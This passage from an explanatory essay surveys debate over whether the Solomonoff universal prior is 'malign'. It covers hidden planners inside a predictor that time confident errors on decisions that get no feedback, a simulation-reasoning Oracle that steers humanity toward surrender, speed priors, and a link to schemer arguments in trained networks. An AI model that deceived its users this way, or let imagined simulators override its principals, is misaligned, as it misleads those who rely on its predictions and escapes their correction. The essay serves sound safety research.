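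The critic also argued that the beings couldn't control their output, since for every program that prints a 1 in response to some action, an equally short one prints a 0. Christiano answered that they would send the user's entire data followed by the bit they want the user to expect. If the data are 0110 and they want the user to expect a 1, they send 01101. A channel that reverses every bit prints 10010, which the user's first observation, a 0, has already ruled out. Any channel that has matched the data in this way also prints the last bit as they intended.

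Both sides are guessing at nearly every number. Wyeth adds that the beings' universe would have to produce intelligent life fairly early, have plenty of computing power, and contain beings who care a lot about other universes. They might also have to coordinate with rivals who want different predictions. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### What Solomonoff's error bound rules out

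In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth objects that Solomonoff induction comes with a guarantee. The bound given earlier, K × ln 2 for a true process of complexity K, counts the errors in the probabilities of both 0 and 1. These are equal in size, so counting only one of them gives

total expected squared error ≤ K × ln(2)/2.

For a true process of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. The beings could keep the predicted probability wrong by 0.5 for at most about 1,386 predictions. Lasting manipulation is therefore impossible with enough data.

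But a single prediction can add at most 1 to this total, however disastrous its consequences. The limit on log loss leads to the same conclusion. Over any sequence of data, the predictor loses at most K bits more than the true process. A prediction that gives only 1% probability to something the true process was certain of adds 6.6 bits to the loss, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows about 150 such predictions. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person is reassured by this kind of limit, and another replies that hidden planners can stay well within it and choose when to make their mistakes.

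After one confident mistake by the malign program, the intended program would outweigh it, even if the malign program previously had 2^365 times as much weight. That helps only if people find out about the mistake in time. In the sealed-room example, they might act on the predicted report and never send anyone into the room, so no observation would test the prediction.

A reply to Wentworth's review therefore says that the problem arises only if some important decisions never get feedback and the malign programs can recognise those decisions. If people could check every important prediction and recover from mistakes, the malignness of the prior wouldn't matter. Wentworth partly agrees, but thinks suitable training data for every kind of decision the beings could recognise would be enough. He also points out that the guarantee covers only computable worlds. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable,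 so a world that responds to its predictions may fall outside the guarantee.

One defence is to act only when all the reasonably probable programs make the same prediction, as Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator does. If a predictor compares every program with at least a billionth of the total weight, the true program is included only if it is within about 30 bits of the malign ones. The defence would therefore fail in the example with a 365-bit gap.

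Xu suggests making the choice of universal computer depend on precise historical details. Beings who couldn't predict our choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained by concentrating on users with a suitable language. This defence works only if they can't simulate our history accurately.

### The version with simulations

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. In his example, a very capable AI called the Oracle honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the Oracle whether humanity's president will approve of the outcome ten years from now, first if humanity goes to war and then if it gives in to the aliens' demands.

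By any ordinary calculation, war would turn out better than giving in. But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because many civilisations might run low-compute simulations of an Oracle facing such a decision. It also concludes that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens', and so could make the simulated president approve of giving in and disapprove of war. The Oracle honestly predicts that giving in will bring approval, and the real humans give in.

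Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for every real case. If the president approves of giving in only in the simulations, the Oracle puts the chance of approval at 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for this probability. A real decision might affect a whole region of space, while a simulated one affects very little. If the real decision matters a million times as much as each simulated one, war is better by 1,000,000 to 1,000. An agent that weighs consequences this way would choose war even if it agreed with the Oracle about the probabilities.

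In Matolcsi's version, the simulators win by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's a single simulation could be enough if it has a short description. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, which need to be weighted somehow.

Under a simplicity prior, the combined weight of a trillion simulations depends on how many bits it takes to locate each one. If each takes 400 bits, together they have a trillion times the weight of one, which is equivalent to saving 40 bits. But if one takes only 10 bits and the rest take 400, the rest add almost nothing. Wyeth makes a similar point in reply to a commenter who worried about trillions of simulations.

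Commenters on Matolcsi's post also doubted that an Oracle could learn anything about the simulators' values. If every goal is equally likely, the simulators' possible rewards and punishments cancel out. Matolcsi replies that nearly all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and then does it. The Oracle could therefore favour that choice without knowing any particular simulator's goals.

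### Limits on computation

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The beings can influence the universal prior, but they live in a computable universe and the prior is uncomputable, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it or understand it well enough to exploit it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute. But a practical substitute would favour fast programs, and the beings couldn't influence it because a program that simulates a whole universe before making its first useful prediction is extremely slow.

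One reply is that people often influence decisions they can't simulate. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness it will look for without simulating it. nostalgebraist answers that approximations can change the problem completely when a predictor contains beings reasoning about that predictor. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could settle the disagreement.

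A speed prior, which also penalises running time, makes the beings' malign program less probable, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose their universe has to run for 10^60 steps. The simplified speed prior adds log2(10^60), or about 199 bits, which raises the malign program's total from 235 to 434 bits. A fast predictor that takes 10,000 bits to write and a billion steps to run has a total of about 10,030 bits. The malign program would therefore still be the more probable of the two, although no physical computer could run it.

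A strict time limit would exclude the slow program. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. The resulting predictor has a guarantee like Solomonoff's, but only relative to programs within those limits. Another commenter points out that the time limit also excludes any full simulation of our universe. The best remaining program might be a planner that reasons efficiently about the data and has goals of its own.

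Xu describes an argument by Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could contain such planners. A program might quickly search for a neural network that solves its task, then use that network. Finding a network that wastes no computation would take longer, so the fastest program overall might use one that wastes some. That network could use the spare computation to pursue another goal.

### Does the argument apply to trained networks?

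The original argument doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because they can't simulate anything like a universe. A model with 32 billion parameters, like Olmo3-32B, does roughly 64 billion arithmetic operations per token. Even a million tokens of reasoning would take about 6 × 10^16 operations, far fewer than the 10^60 steps in the example above.

Some researchers nevertheless expect a related problem. According to Xu, Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks and concluded that they are likely to generalise catastrophically. In a review of Xu's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the details of Solomonoff induction matter little, and that an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as explanations of its own observations, and can reason well enough about which civilisations might simulate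 it. The AI doesn't have to run those civilisations' universes, since it can infer what they would probably do. Kosoy thinks the problem could affect neural networks and systems with speed priors.

This is closer to Matolcsi's version, and whether it applies depends on what the AI does with its conclusions. A model could think it is probably in a simulation and still do what its users ask. In the comments on Xu's post, someone suggests training AI systems to dislike this kind of reasoning, or to stop and ask for help when it conflicts with their other motives. A commenter on Matolcsi's post adds that anyone could manipulate an AI that took such arguments seriously by claiming to be its simulator, so developers would train this weakness out of commercial models early on. Matolcsi agrees that training won't produce an Oracle like the one in the story, and thinks probably none of this matters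 in practice in the medium term.

Other participants also doubt the argument's practical importance. The person who replied to Wentworth about missing feedback thinks the malignness of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. For it to matter, the predictor would have to be much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and developers should avoid that situation for other reasons. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks that the argument applies to hand-built designs with a separate module for working out where the AI is, and that systems developed from language models are unlikely to have such a module.

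Training could still produce a planner inside a network directly, without any simulated universe. The argument about malign priors then becomes much the same as Hubinger's argument about schemers. Both depend on how many bits the planner takes under the network's own prior, compared with a predictor that has no goals.

Ebtekar and colleagues say there is evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Even if they do, this is weak evidence that they share its malign hypotheses. As with "safe" and "saferous", we can't distinguish a malign predictor from a harmless one using data on which they agree.
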